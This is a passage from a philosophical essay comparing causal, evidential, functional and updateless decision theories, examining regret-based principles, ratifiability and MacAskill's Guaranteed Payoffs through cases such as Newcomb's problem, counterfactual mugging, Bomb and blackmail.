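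Later she has forgotten whether she bought the ticket, and she learns whether she won. If she won, she hopes she didn't buy it, because she would then have $1,000 instead of $999. If she didn't win, she also hopes she didn't buy it, because she would have saved $1. She could be certain when she bought the ticket that she would later hope this, and buying it was still the right choice. Schwarz concludes that rational people may violate Desire Reflection as Arntzenius states it. He adds that he hadn't read Arntzenius's paper very carefully and might have missed its point.

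He prefers a conditional version of the principle. If Mary supposes that she will later value an option at x, then on that supposition she should value it at x now. EDT satisfies this version. In Newcomb's problem, if she supposes that she will value taking both boxes at $11, she is supposing that the $10 is there, in which case taking both is worth $11.

The lottery weakens the case against EDT. EDT's values violate Desire Reflection over the ticket, where its advice is good, so a violation in Newcomb's problem doesn't show that taking one box is wrong. But this doesn't show that the principle is false. Arntzenius can say that the lottery reveals another fault in how EDT measures desirability, since Mary, in her later hope, ignores the fact that buying a ticket is what usually wins the prize.

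A follower of CDT takes this into account. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she did and didn't buy the ticket, and that the error would occur independently of whether the ticket wins. If she learns that she won, having bought the ticket is worth about $999 to her and not having bought it about 30 cents. If she learns that she didn't win, having bought it is worth about $332, because there is a one-in-three chance that she passed up a winning ticket, and not having bought it is worth about 3 cents. She prefers having bought it in both cases, and the two values of having bought it, weighted by probability, average out to the $499 she started with.

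The informed friend also treats the lottery differently from Newcomb's problem. Half the time, a friend who knows whether the ticket will win tells her to buy it, while a friend who can see into the closed box always tells her to take both boxes. Schwarz's conditional version of Piaf's maxim misses this difference. Mary satisfies it even though she knows she will want both boxes whatever she sees, so it can't replace the maxim.

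In *Regrets?* (2009), Robert Williams accepts that EDT violates the principle but asks why the desires that guide action have to obey it. Suppose someone faced Newcomb's problem yesterday and can't remember what she did. If she cares only about money, she hopes she took one box, because she expects to find more in her bank account if she did. At breakfast someone will tell her what the boxes contained, and from then on she will hope she took both. Her hopes violate reflection, and Williams sees nothing wrong with them. But the argument that she should listen to her better-informed future self seems to apply to hopes too, so he asks for a reason to treat the desires that rationalise action differently.

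Arntzenius's arguments don't give an independent reason to accept Desire Reflection. The orange juice example concerns actions, but he concedes that a customer with foresight can avoid the loss. The example of the friend behind the glass is persuasive because the money is either there or not, and the agent's choice can't change that. Someone who thinks that only the effects of a choice matter already has a reason to take both boxes. Someone who disagrees can treat her foreseen wish for the extra $1,000 as a hope like the one at breakfast. Desire Reflection describes their disagreement very precisely, but it doesn't give either of them an independent reason to change her mind.

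### Before the coin lands

Even if the principle is sound, it doesn't imply that everyone who ends up with regret chose irrationally. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging the agent chooses a policy before Omega makes his forecast, and will then see how the coin lands.

| | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | $4,950 | $0 |
| After she sees heads | $10,000 | $0 |
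| After she sees tails | −$100 | $0 |
| Average of heads and tails | $4,950 | $0 |

The first and last rows are the same, so the policy of paying satisfies Desire Reflection. She can't yet be sure she will regret it. A friend who already knew how the coin would land would recommend paying if it was heads and refusing if it was tails, so she can't know in advance what he would advise. If she follows Desire Reflection and gives each possible future self her due weight, she should plan to pay.

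EDT gives the same table even if Omega has already made his forecast, provided that the agent learns only how the coin landed. The coin is fair whatever her policy is, so her policy is no evidence about what she will see, and the two sums that differed in Mary's case are equal here. Desire Reflection exposes the conflict in Newcomb's problem because the act there is evidence about what she will observe.

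The result changes if a follower of EDT will also learn what Omega forecast. Once she knows the forecast, the two policies are equally good on heads, and paying is $100 worse on tails. So she expects that she will prefer refusing by an average of $50, although she now prefers paying by $4,950. This is the same kind of violation as Mary's. A follower of CDT who plans at this stage avoids it, because she already prefers refusing by $50.

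Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor is harder to classify, because an agent who plans to leave the $1,000 is already certain she will regret it. Yet if she adopted the plan before the predictor made his forecast, the plan is why the box is full. After looking, she still prefers having had this plan ($1,000,000) to having had the plan of taking both ($1,000). Her plan therefore satisfies Desire Reflection when the principle is applied to the plan, even though she can foresee wanting to break the plan.

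### After the coin lands tails

After tails the agent knows she will regret paying, but paying doesn't violate Desire Reflection. The principle compares what she wants now with what she expects to want later, and because she has nothing more to learn, the two don't differ. If she values paying at −$100 now, she will value it at −$100 afterwards. If she pays anyway, she acts against her own ranking, which is a different fault.

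A follower of UDT doesn't even have that fault. Paying is still worth $4,950 to her after she sees tails, so she foresees no change in her values. Weak Desire Reflection doesn't apply to her either, because it concerns violations that come from conditioning on evidence, and she doesn't condition when she ranks policies.

A critic who calls her irrational needs the further premise that an agent should rank her options by what each would bring her, given everything she has observed and holding fixed everything the act can't affect. By that measure, paying is $100 worse than refusing, so it is the wrong choice. But the premise gives this verdict without any appeal to regret. Saying that she can foresee her regret only repeats that refusing ranks higher by this measure, which she knows and thinks irrelevant.

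The critic might argue for the premise from the case of the friend who knows more. After tails, the agent knows more than she did when she planned to pay, so perhaps she should follow her present judgement instead of the plan. But when she made the plan, she already allowed for what she would think on seeing tails and what she would think on seeing heads. When she sees tails, she learns which of these judgements she now has. She and the critic disagree about whether she should disregard the other one.

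Arntzenius doesn't defend the premise. He doesn't need to, because his dispute is between EDT and CDT, and both require an agent to use what she has observed when she ranks her acts. He lets Mary see the contents only after she has typed her choice because, as he explains in a note, followers of the two theories make the same choice once they have seen the contents.

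## Does ratifiability make regret into a sound test?

After the coin lands tails, the agent in counterfactual mugging has nothing more to learn about the world, so a principle about what she will want once she knows more doesn't apply to her. But a critic could argue that deciding on an act can itself give her evidence about what kind of person she is and what a predictor expected of her, and that this evidence may make another act look better. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test based on this idea in 1983.

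### Jeffrey's test

Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* gave EDT its standard form. According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that an act's value as evidence is not always a good guide to choice, and he introduced ratifiability to handle such cases within his own framework. Informally, a ratifiable act is one that is "optimal if chosen".

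The inequality comes from a talk by Joyce (2009), *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. Act A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

U(A || A) ≥ U(B || A).

U(B || A) is the expected utility that the agent would assign to B if she had irrevocably decided on A. U(A || A) and U(B || A) both use the beliefs she would have after deciding on A, and differ only in the act. We can imagine her doing B after deciding on A because her hand slips.

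In Newcomb's problem with box B closed and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the values are:

| Supposing she has decided to | Chance that B is full | Value of taking only B | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Take both | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

If she has decided to take only B, she thinks it is almost certainly full, and if she has decided to take both, she thinks B is almost certainly empty. Either way, taking both looks $1,000 better, so it is the only ratifiable choice. Someone who takes only B regrets the decision as soon as she makes it, before she opens anything.

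A follower of EDT who adds the test therefore takes both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the procedure as pushing her probability of taking only B to zero.

The test compares values within a row, whereas someone who takes only B compares the $990,000 in the first row with the $11,000 in the second. Comparing within a row assumes that the contents of B would have been the same if she had acted differently. CDT and FDT disagree about that assumption, so the test can't settle their dispute.

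### Jeffrey's later doubts

Jeffrey writes in the book chapter *Decision* that the test "proved to break down in certain cases". He had already recast it in 1988 and 1993, and by then he doubted that Newcomb problems were decisions at all.

He thinks they include too much information. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that B is empty if she takes both boxes and 1% sure that it is empty if she takes one. Suppose she is also 99% sure that she will take both if B is empty. These three numbers imply that her chance of taking both is exactly 50%, but that chance must be able to change while she is making up her mind. The argument doesn't affect the version above, which gives the predictor's accuracy for each act but leaves open her chance of taking both.

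Jeffrey also asks what stays constant while someone deliberates. In an ordinary decision, the probability of each outcome given each act stays the same as the act becomes more or less likely. He contrasts this with the hypothesis, which the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously in the 1950s, that one gene might both incline people to smoke and cause lung cancer. On Jeffrey's figures, a smoker who thinks there is a 30% chance that she has the bad version of the gene has a 9.3% chance of cancer if she continues and 2.5% if she quits. If she knew which version she had, her chance would be 20% with the bad version and 1% with the good one, whether or not she quit. Her apparent reason to quit would therefore disappear as she learned which version she had.

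Jeffrey thinks such a smoker is finding out what she has already decided. He compares Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's endless staircase, where each step makes sense but the whole is impossible. He acknowledges, however, that a person facing two boxes can surely choose to take one or both.

### Once the contents are in view

An agent who sees that box B is full remains certain of it whichever act she decides on, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only B in both rows of the table. After the coin lands tails, refusing is worth $100 more than paying, whether she supposes she has decided to pay or to refuse.

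Once she has observed x, U(b || a) is u(b, x) in the notation for post-observation regret, the payoff of act b given x. An act is ratifiable exactly when R(a, x) = 0, so saying that paying is unratifiable just means that she will regret it. The ratifiability test adds something only when a decision is evidence about facts she doesn't yet know.

### Cases where every act fails

Even when the agent doesn't know all the facts, ratifiability is a doubtful guide. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a case called Death in Damascus. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, gives a version with numbers. Death tells a person in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she values her life at $1,000. Death predicted yesterday which city she would be in, and he can no longer change his plans. His predictions are never wrong.

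| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

If she has decided to stay, she expects Death to be in Damascus, and fleeing looks $999 better. If she has decided to flee, she expects him to be in Aleppo, and staying looks $1,001 better. Neither act is ratifiable, and they are her only options, so a rule against unratifiable acts would make both irrational.

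In 2007 Andy Egan used cases of this kind against CDT. In the best known, a person can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She thinks the world would be much better without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she would much rather live in a world with psychopaths than die. As long as she thinks she is probably not a psychopath, pressing looks better. If she decides to press, she has strong evidence that she is one, and refraining looks better. If she decides to refrain, pressing looks better again, so both acts fail the test. Many people think it is obvious that she should refrain, and ratifiability can't explain why.

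Joyce works out the numbers for another of Egan's cases, Murder Lesion. A woman is aiming a gun at a king. If she kills him, a golden age follows, which is worth 10 to her. If she shoots and misses, he has her tortured, which is worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else.

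At first she thinks there is a 30% chance that she has the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But 75% of people who shoot have the lesion, so if she decided to shoot, she would expect shooting to bring −5. Only 12.5% of people who refrain have it, so if she decided to refrain, she would expect shooting to bring 7.5.

Randomising doesn't fix the test here. Under the usual assumptions of game theory, there is always a ratifiable mixed strategy. But Joyce notes that if the agent lets a coin unrelated to the lesion decide, her belief about the lesion stays at 30%. The coin is then worth 2 and shooting outright is worth 4, so she would regret leaving it to the coin. Others have tried to defend CDT by describing deliberation that ends in a mixed decision. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that for many of Egan's cases this relies on a wrong calculation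 of expected utility.

### Joyce's two principles

Joyce separates two ways of turning regret into a rule:

- No Regrets (strong): an agent can't rationally choose an act if she knows that she will regret choosing it once she has chosen it.
- No Regrets (weak): she can't rationally choose such an act if there is also an alternative that she would not regret choosing.

Joyce rejects the strong principle. He denies Egan's claims that CDT requires the woman to shoot and that refraining is the only rational choice. On Joyce's account, she should act on her expected utilities only once they reflect all her evidence about what her acts would cause, including what she has noticed about her own inclinations, and only if they are compatible with her being confident that she will do what is best.

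Her first evaluation fails these conditions. It favours shooting, which gives her reason to expect she will shoot. That expectation is evidence that she has the lesion, so shooting becomes less attractive. She keeps revising until she thinks there is a 50% chance that she has the lesion. Both acts are then worth 0, and she may do either.

Her probability of shooting at that point depends on what she holds fixed as she revises. It ends up at 40% if she holds fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, and at 60% if she holds fixed how often shooters and non-shooters have the lesion. Joyce prefers 40%, but says he has no principled argument for ruling out the other approach.

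She will regret whatever she does. In the 40% version, if she shoots, she will think there is an 87.5% chance that she has the lesion and will expect a payoff of −7.5. If she refrains, she will think the chance is 25% and that shooting would have had an expected payoff of 5. Joyce sees no problem with this, because neither act is ratifiable.

In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012), Joyce argues against Arntzenius that an agent in Egan's cases can rationally choose an act she knows she will regret. On his view, rationality requires only that she maximise causal expected utility from a standpoint that accurately reflects her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. Levinstein and Soares report that Arntzenius, by contrast, thinks causal decision theory ultimately determines what she should believe about her own act, but not which act is rational.

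### The weak principle

Egan's cases don't refute the weak principle, since none of them offers an act that the agent would not regret. The weak principle also forbids the acts that the critics want to forbid, which are taking only box B in Newcomb's problem and paying after tails. The agent would regret each of these acts and would not regret the alternative.

But following the weak principle leads to bad choices in other cases. Suppose a predictor who is never wrong has forecast which of three buttons an agent will press and set the prizes accordingly.

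| | Forecast: red | Forecast: blue | Forecast: grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $900 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Press blue | $1,000 | $900 | $0 |
| Press grey | $0 | $0 | $1 |

If she decides on red or blue, she will wish she had pressed the other. Grey is the only button she would not regret, so the weak principle requires her to press it and collect $1, even though anyone who presses red or blue gets $900.

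CDT also permits red and blue on Joyce's account of deliberation, so this isn't just the old complaint that one-boxers end up richer. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to press red or blue, each is worth $950 to her and grey is worth nothing. If she starts to lean toward red, blue becomes more attractive and she moves back toward equal odds. She can settle there and pick either button, although she will regret the $100 she missed. Joyce presents his cases as refuting only the strong principle, but his method conflicts with the weak one here.

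Demanding that a choice still look good once the agent has made it may also mean giving up the Sure Thing Principle. If two jackets are equally good on dry days, which is better overall should depend only on how they compare on wet days. The principle generalises this to any condition that the agent's choice doesn't influence. Orthodox CDT satisfies it, but Dmitri Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that, given some minimal assumptions, no stable decision theory does.

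Critics of paying therefore can't assume that all causal theorists condemn foreseeable regret. Joyce is one of CDT's leading defenders, and Plommer tentatively sides with him. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, also defends CDT, but by arguing that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions. A causal theorist who rejects regret as a criterion can still say that the agent should refuse after tails, because refusing causes a better outcome.

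### Can a whole policy be ratifiable?

A defender of paying might apply the test to the policy instead of the act. Suppose Omega is infallible, and an agent has decided on a policy but hasn't yet seen the coin. To compare her policy with the other one, she has to determine whether Omega would have made a different forecast if she had chosen that one.

| | Value of the policy of paying | Value of the policy of refusing |
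|---|---|---|
| She has decided to pay, and the forecast stays fixed | $4,950 | $5,000 |
| She has decided to refuse, and the forecast stays fixed | −$50 | $0 |
| The forecast varies with her policy, whichever she has decided on | $4,950 | $0 |

If the forecast stays fixed, someone who has decided to pay expects that Omega has predicted she will pay. By switching to refusing, she would still get the $10,000 on heads and would save $100 on tails, an average gain of $50, so only refusing is ratifiable. If the forecast varies with her policy, she would lose the $10,000 by switching, and only paying is ratifiable.

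The two versions of the test correspond to the two measures defined earlier. If the forecast stays fixed, an agent's gain from the best switch equals her policy's average post-observation regret, which is $50 for paying. If the forecast changes with the policy, the gain equals the policy's ex ante loss, which is $4,950 for refusing. Similarly, in transparent Newcomb with a fixed forecast, an agent with the best policy would gain her average regret of $990 by always taking both boxes.

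Once Omega has made his forecast, a follower of CDT holds it fixed, while a follower of FDT still lets it vary. Ratifiability can't decide between the two theories, since each theory's policy is ratifiable under that theory but not under the other.

### FDT without ratification

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT doesn't need ratification procedures. They consider the objection that, in Newcomb's problem, a follower of FDT who is nearly certain that she will take only B is 99% sure that B is full, and so should switch to taking both boxes. They answer that, however sure she is that B is full, she still evaluates taking both by supposing that her decision procedure has a different output. Her decision therefore doesn't change the value of either act, and she has no reason to revise it.

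Levinstein and Soares apply the same reasoning to Death in Damascus. Death will be in Aleppo if the agent's procedure outputs "flee" and in Damascus if it outputs "stay". She will die either way, and fleeing costs $1, so she stays. If she then meets Death and holds his location fixed, her regret is $999, but she doesn't think she could have escaped by choosing Aleppo. On Joyce's version of CDT, she may pay the dollar to flee, although she is certain to die.

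Levinstein and Soares take a sharper example from Arif Ahmed. The traveller may now flee for free, or pay $1 for a truly random coin that will choose her city. Death can foresee whether she buys the coin but not how it lands. With the coin she has a 50% chance of survival, for an expected value of $499. Without it she is sure to die. Yet a follower of CDT doesn't buy it, because whatever she believes about where Death is, she calculates that at least one of staying and fleeing has an expected value of $500 or more. If she buys it anyway and thinks Death equally likely to be in either city, causal reasoning leads her to regret spending the dollar, even though buying the coin was the only option that could save her life.

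FDT can do without ratification only if we know what varies with the agent's decision procedure. For the psychopath button, Levinstein and Soares suggest that being a psychopath consists partly in what one would decide in such situations. A follower of FDT then refrains, because if she pressed the button she would be a psychopath. But they allow another reading, on which the condition bypasses her reasoning and sometimes controls her act directly. They read Murder Lesion this way. In their version, she has a 20% chance of having the lesion, and the payoff is −30 for a miss and 10 for a hit. When her reasoning does control her act, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so she shoots. They concede that people who shoot may end up worse off on average than people who refrain, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control.

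## Must an agent take the better option once she knows every payoff?

In the three-button case, a rule against regret costs the agent hundreds of dollars, but only because she doesn't know which button the predictor has forecast. A critic of paying can avoid this result by limiting the rule to agents who know everything that affects their payoffs. The philosopher William MacAskill gives such a rule, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, in his LessWrong post *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Under this rule, an agent who is certain about the state of the world and about how much utility each act would bring her should choose the act that brings the most.

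MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory has to respect Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain of every payoff should choose the largest. Expected utility is for weighing outcomes an agent is unsure of, so she doesn't need it when she is sure of them all. CDT and EDT disagree about Newcomb's problem with box B closed, but Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply there because the agent doesn't know what she would get. A follower of EDT can therefore take only box B without violating the principle, even though her choice fails Jeffrey's test and conflicts with Desire Reflection.

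FDT and UDT violate Guaranteed Payoffs. They tell an agent to pay after the coin lands tails and to leave the $1,000 beside a full box B, even though she knows in both cases that the other act would bring her more. The principle requires her to refuse to pay and to take both boxes. In the notation for post-observation regret, it requires her to choose an act with R(a, x) = 0 whenever she is certain of the payoffs. The critics needed a premise like this to turn foreseeable regret into an objection.

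Someone might object that nobody is ever completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill answers that a person gives probability 1 to everything in her evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

### Bomb

MacAskill's main example, Bomb, increases what the agent loses by following the best policy from $100 to her life. She must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and she has to pay $100 to take it. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of her to see which box she would take. If he predicted Right, he put a bomb in Left. If he predicted Left, he put nothing in it. He errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. He left a note explaining that he predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, has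 a happy life, and knows that she will never meet anyone again or face another choice that somebody has predicted.

CDT and EDT recommend taking Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, although the agent knows this will kill her. If her decision procedure had output "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too, the predictor would not have placed the bomb, and she would have saved $100.

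As in transparent Newcomb, the verdict depends on what the predictor forecasts. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the real agent can plan to take Left if Left is empty and Right if Left holds a bomb. A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that UDT then recommends Right. The case is a problem for FDT and UDT only if the simulated agent also saw the bomb and the note, because the bomb's presence then depends only on what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

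Let F be the amount of money whose loss she would consider as bad as burning to death. If she would take Right on seeing the bomb, the predictor almost always foresees this, and she loses $100. If she would take Left, there is a 1 in 10²⁴ chance that he gets her wrong and she burns. Taking Left is the better policy when

F / 10²⁴ < $100,

which means that F is less than $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If she values her life at $1 trillion, the policy of taking Left has an expected loss of a trillionth of a dollar. Anyone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a far greater risk of a horrible death.

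Compare the regret that the best policy leaves with what an agent would lose on average by avoiding it.

| | Regret of the policy-optimal choice | Ex ante loss of the policy that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | $100 | $4,950 |
| Transparent Newcomb, B full | $1,000 | $979,010 |
| Bomb | F − $100 | about $100 |

In the first two cases, the agent gives up a little because of a policy that was worth a lot, but in Bomb she gives up her life because of a policy that was worth $100. This makes Bomb the hardest case for anyone who thinks she should follow the best policy. She doesn't even get the $100. Someone who leaves $1,000 beside a full box probably has the million because of her policy, but someone who takes Left in front of a bomb faces the bomb only because the predictor was wrong about her. She also can't defend her choice by its effect on her reputation or on later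 predictions, because it won't have any.

### Does it matter that the case almost never happens?

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), also on LessWrong, accepts that FDT recommends Left and defends the recommendation. Someone who would take Left even after seeing a bomb there will almost certainly never see one. The post quotes a comment on MacAskill's post, which says that judging her by the one case where the predictor failed is like calling the passengers of a crashed plane morons for having boarded it.

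But the passengers didn't know that their plane would crash, and the agent can see the bomb. She is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that the plane will crash and boards anyway because flying is usually safe. The comparison is unfair to her in one respect, because the passenger could have had the policy of flying unless warned, which is safer and has almost no downside. If the agent in Bomb has the policy of taking Left unless it holds a bomb, she will almost certainly find a bomb there.

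In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog restates MacAskill's criticism and adds a case in which the defender can't appeal to rarity. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates the agent to find out whether she would painfully cut off her own leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. He wakes her only if he predicts that she would.

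Suppose waking up is worth W to her and losing the leg costs her C. Her expected payoff is 0.999 × (W − C) if she would cut off the leg and 0.001 × W if she wouldn't. Cutting it off is the better policy if W is more than about 1.001 times C, so FDT recommends it even if being awake is worth only slightly more to her than the leg. A follower of FDT has a 99.9% chance of waking up and having to do it, so her defender can't reply that she will almost never be in this position. He has to say that she gives up the leg to be awake, just as she would give up the $1,000 to get the million. Bentham's Bulldog answers that by then she is certain to be awake, so cutting off the leg can't make that more likely.

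Another commenter on MacAskill's post thinks Bomb exploits a common bias. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning them to death, for reasons unrelated to FDT. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, so that the agent's regret for taking Left is only $900 and the recommendation no longer sounds insane. Bias may explain why people dislike the policy of taking Left, but it doesn't explain why they think she should take Right once she has seen the bomb, because by then she isn't weighing a tiny chance of burning.

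A real person in her position should take Right even according to FDT, because she couldn't be sure enough of the story about the predictor. If she gives probability p to the bomb being there whatever she was disposed to do, the policy of taking Left has an expected loss of at least p × F, where F is the loss if the bomb goes off. That can be better than losing $100 only if p is below $100/F. If F is $10 million, p must be below 1 in 100,000, and nobody should be that confident in a dead stranger's predictive powers. MacAskill's objection therefore concerns an idealised agent, but his opponents also rely on idealised agents when they argue for paying Omega.

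*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) offers a different defence, arguing that the agent doesn't know that taking Left will kill her, because she might be the predictor's simulation. If that is right, she isn't certain of her payoffs, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to Bomb. This defence gives no reason to reject the principle itself, and it works only for predictors who run simulations. A commenter on the post imagines a predictor who carefully analysed the agent's brain instead. The agent then has no particular reason to think she is a simulation, but as far as the commenter can see, FDT still recommends Left.

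### Two blackmailers

Schwarz objects to functional decision theory (FDT) with a blackmail case. An agent has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay. The agent is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone. According to Schwarz, FDT tells her to refuse because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. He can't see how this is relevant, since she is already being blackmailed and avoiding it "isn't on the table".

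How reliable the blackmailer must be for FDT to recommend refusing depends on how bad ruin is. Suppose it is as bad as losing $1,000,000. He blackmails everyone who would pay and, by mistake, a fraction e of those who would refuse. Paying costs $1, and refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is the better policy only if e is less than one in a million. If e is one in a hundred, refusing costs $10,000 on average, and a follower of FDT pays the dollar. When a commenter objected that followers of FDT pay if the demand is small enough, Schwarz agreed that this may be so for some error rates, but replied that a blackmailer can still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing, which is all his objection needs.

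Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case, mechanical blackmail, which they think favours FDT. A blackmailer has written a program that would publish information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent can stop it. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Followers of CDT would pay, so she blackmails them. Followers of FDT would refuse, so if her predictions are never wrong, she does not blackmail them.

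If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, a follower of FDT may get the demand and know that it was an error. She should still refuse if such errors are rare enough. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly runs the program on 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while paying costs $1,000. If the rate is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, and she should pay.

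When the predictor errs 0.09% of the time, mechanical blackmail looks a lot like Bomb. An agent who refuses after the program has started loses $1,000,000 when she could have lost $1,000, so her post-observation regret is $999,000. Her policy saves her $100 on average. Mechanical blackmail seems more favorable to FDT than Bomb does partly because the predictor in the original version is perfect, so no one who follows FDT ever loses the $1,000,000.

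Schwarz admits that his case isn't much of an objection. He thinks it insane not to pay the dollar, Yudkowsky and Soares think it irrational to pay it, and he says neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Comparing how well people do under each theory wouldn't settle the matter unless the two sides first agreed on how to measure success. In a comment on his post, Schwarz suggests comparing the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. By this measure, selfish followers of CDT generally do better than selfish followers of FDT. Among people already facing blackmail, for example, those who pay the dollar do better than those who refuse. He accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, and that he can't prove his measure is the right one.

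### How did the agent get there?

Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Scott Garrabrant, defends the opposite measure in comments on MacAskill's post. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction", and that a theory should be judged by how well its followers do on average under that construction. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor's forecast and his error rate, and given those probabilities, an agent who would take Left does best. Demski compares MacAskill to a gambler who makes an excellent bet, loses, and complains that the bet no longer looks rational.

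If there were no predictor and the agent had to choose between burning and paying $100, FDT would recommend paying. A follower of CDT or EDT sees this as the same problem as Bomb because she faces the same payoffs, but Demski sees it as a completely different problem.

Suppose 10²⁴ people would take Left in front of a bomb and another 10²⁴ would take Right. If we count everyone, as Demski does, about one person in the first group burns and the rest lose nothing, while nearly everyone in the second group loses $100. If we count only the people who see a bomb, as Schwarz's measure requires, everyone who takes Left burns and everyone who takes Right loses $100. Both calculations are correct, but the two sides disagree about whether the people who never see a bomb should count when we judge someone who does.

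The comparison with the gambler doesn't settle this, because a gambler who has lost has no choice left to make, while the agent in Bomb can still take either box. She is more like a gambler who has lost but could walk away without paying, and whether he should pay when nothing can force him to is just as controversial.

MacAskill also argues against judging choices by the agent's prior probabilities. Suppose he is choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. He used to think he preferred avocado, but he has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that avocado has the higher expected utility by his prior, yet he should obviously choose hummus.

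Demski answers that this compares the wrong things, because the policies to compare using the prior include choosing whichever sandwich one turns out to like. Suppose that before tasting he thinks there is a 60% chance that he will prefer avocado, and that the sandwich he prefers is worth 10 to him and the other 6.

| Policy | Expected value before tasting |
|---|---|
| Always choose avocado | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 |
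| Always choose hummus | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6 |
| Choose whichever he prefers after tasting | 10 |

Demski is right that the best policy by MacAskill's prior is to choose hummus if he finds that he prefers it, so the objection fails. As in the umbrella example, nobody sets the payoff of one sandwich according to what MacAskill would do if he preferred the other.

### Is there any neutral ground?

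MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory, and in everyday life nobody disputes it. If one shop sells a kettle for $20 and the shop next door sells the same kettle for $30, one should buy the cheaper kettle. But everyday choices support the policy view equally well, because following the best policy there also means choosing the best act. The two standards conflict only in cases like Bomb and counterfactual mugging, and MacAskill has no argument for his principle there except that violating it seems absurd.

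Defenders of FDT often argue that its followers end up with more utility. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this begs the question, because the theories disagree about which utility counts. A follower of CDT can also say that her theory gets her the most utility that her act could cause. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar and equally fair complaint about causal theorists, who say that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrational people. That reply assumes the disputed claim that taking one box is irrational.

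Demski argues that, by their own standards, followers of CDT or EDT would often choose FDT over their own theory if they could pick a decision procedure for later problems, whereas a follower of FDT would choose FDT again. This asymmetry is real, but it is a weaker objection to CDT in Bomb than it seems. As with a plan to pay Omega, a follower of CDT sees no gain in agreeing to take Left once the predictor has made his forecast, even before she looks into the boxes. MacAskill can also accept that FDT is a good procedure to have adopted and still deny that taking Left is right, since he judges acts separately from the dispositions that produce them.

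Some recent defenders have tried to make FDT easier to accept. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to Bentham's Bulldog by a published decision theorist, grants that FDT may have problems with its definitions and sketches a version meant to avoid them. But better definitions are unlikely to help with Bomb, because UDT also recommends taking Left and doesn't need the definitions that FDT lacks. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) presents the same recommendations as something like cooperation with one's past self, rather than as decision theory. A critic could then keep Guaranteed Payoffs as a rule about how to get the most for oneself, but she would still want to know why anyone owes her past self so much that she should burn to death to save it $100.

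Even without a neutral argument, a person can reject a general standard because it gives a verdict she can't believe, and for many people Bomb is a good reason to reject the policy view. But many people are inclined both to pay Omega $100 after tails and to take Right in front of the bomb. Guaranteed Payoffs rules out the first choice, and the policy view rules out the second unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. To defend both choices, a person would need a third standard that allows the agent to accept a regret of $100 but not a regret as large as her life, even when the larger one is so unlikely that it barely affects the value of her policy.

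## Why do proponents say this regret is irrelevant?

An agent's regret, whether it is $100 or her life, is the difference between what she gets and what she would have got by choosing differently. To work out the second, critics imagine that her act changes but everything it doesn't cause stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is the wrong way to imagine a different choice.

### Two ways to imagine choosing differently

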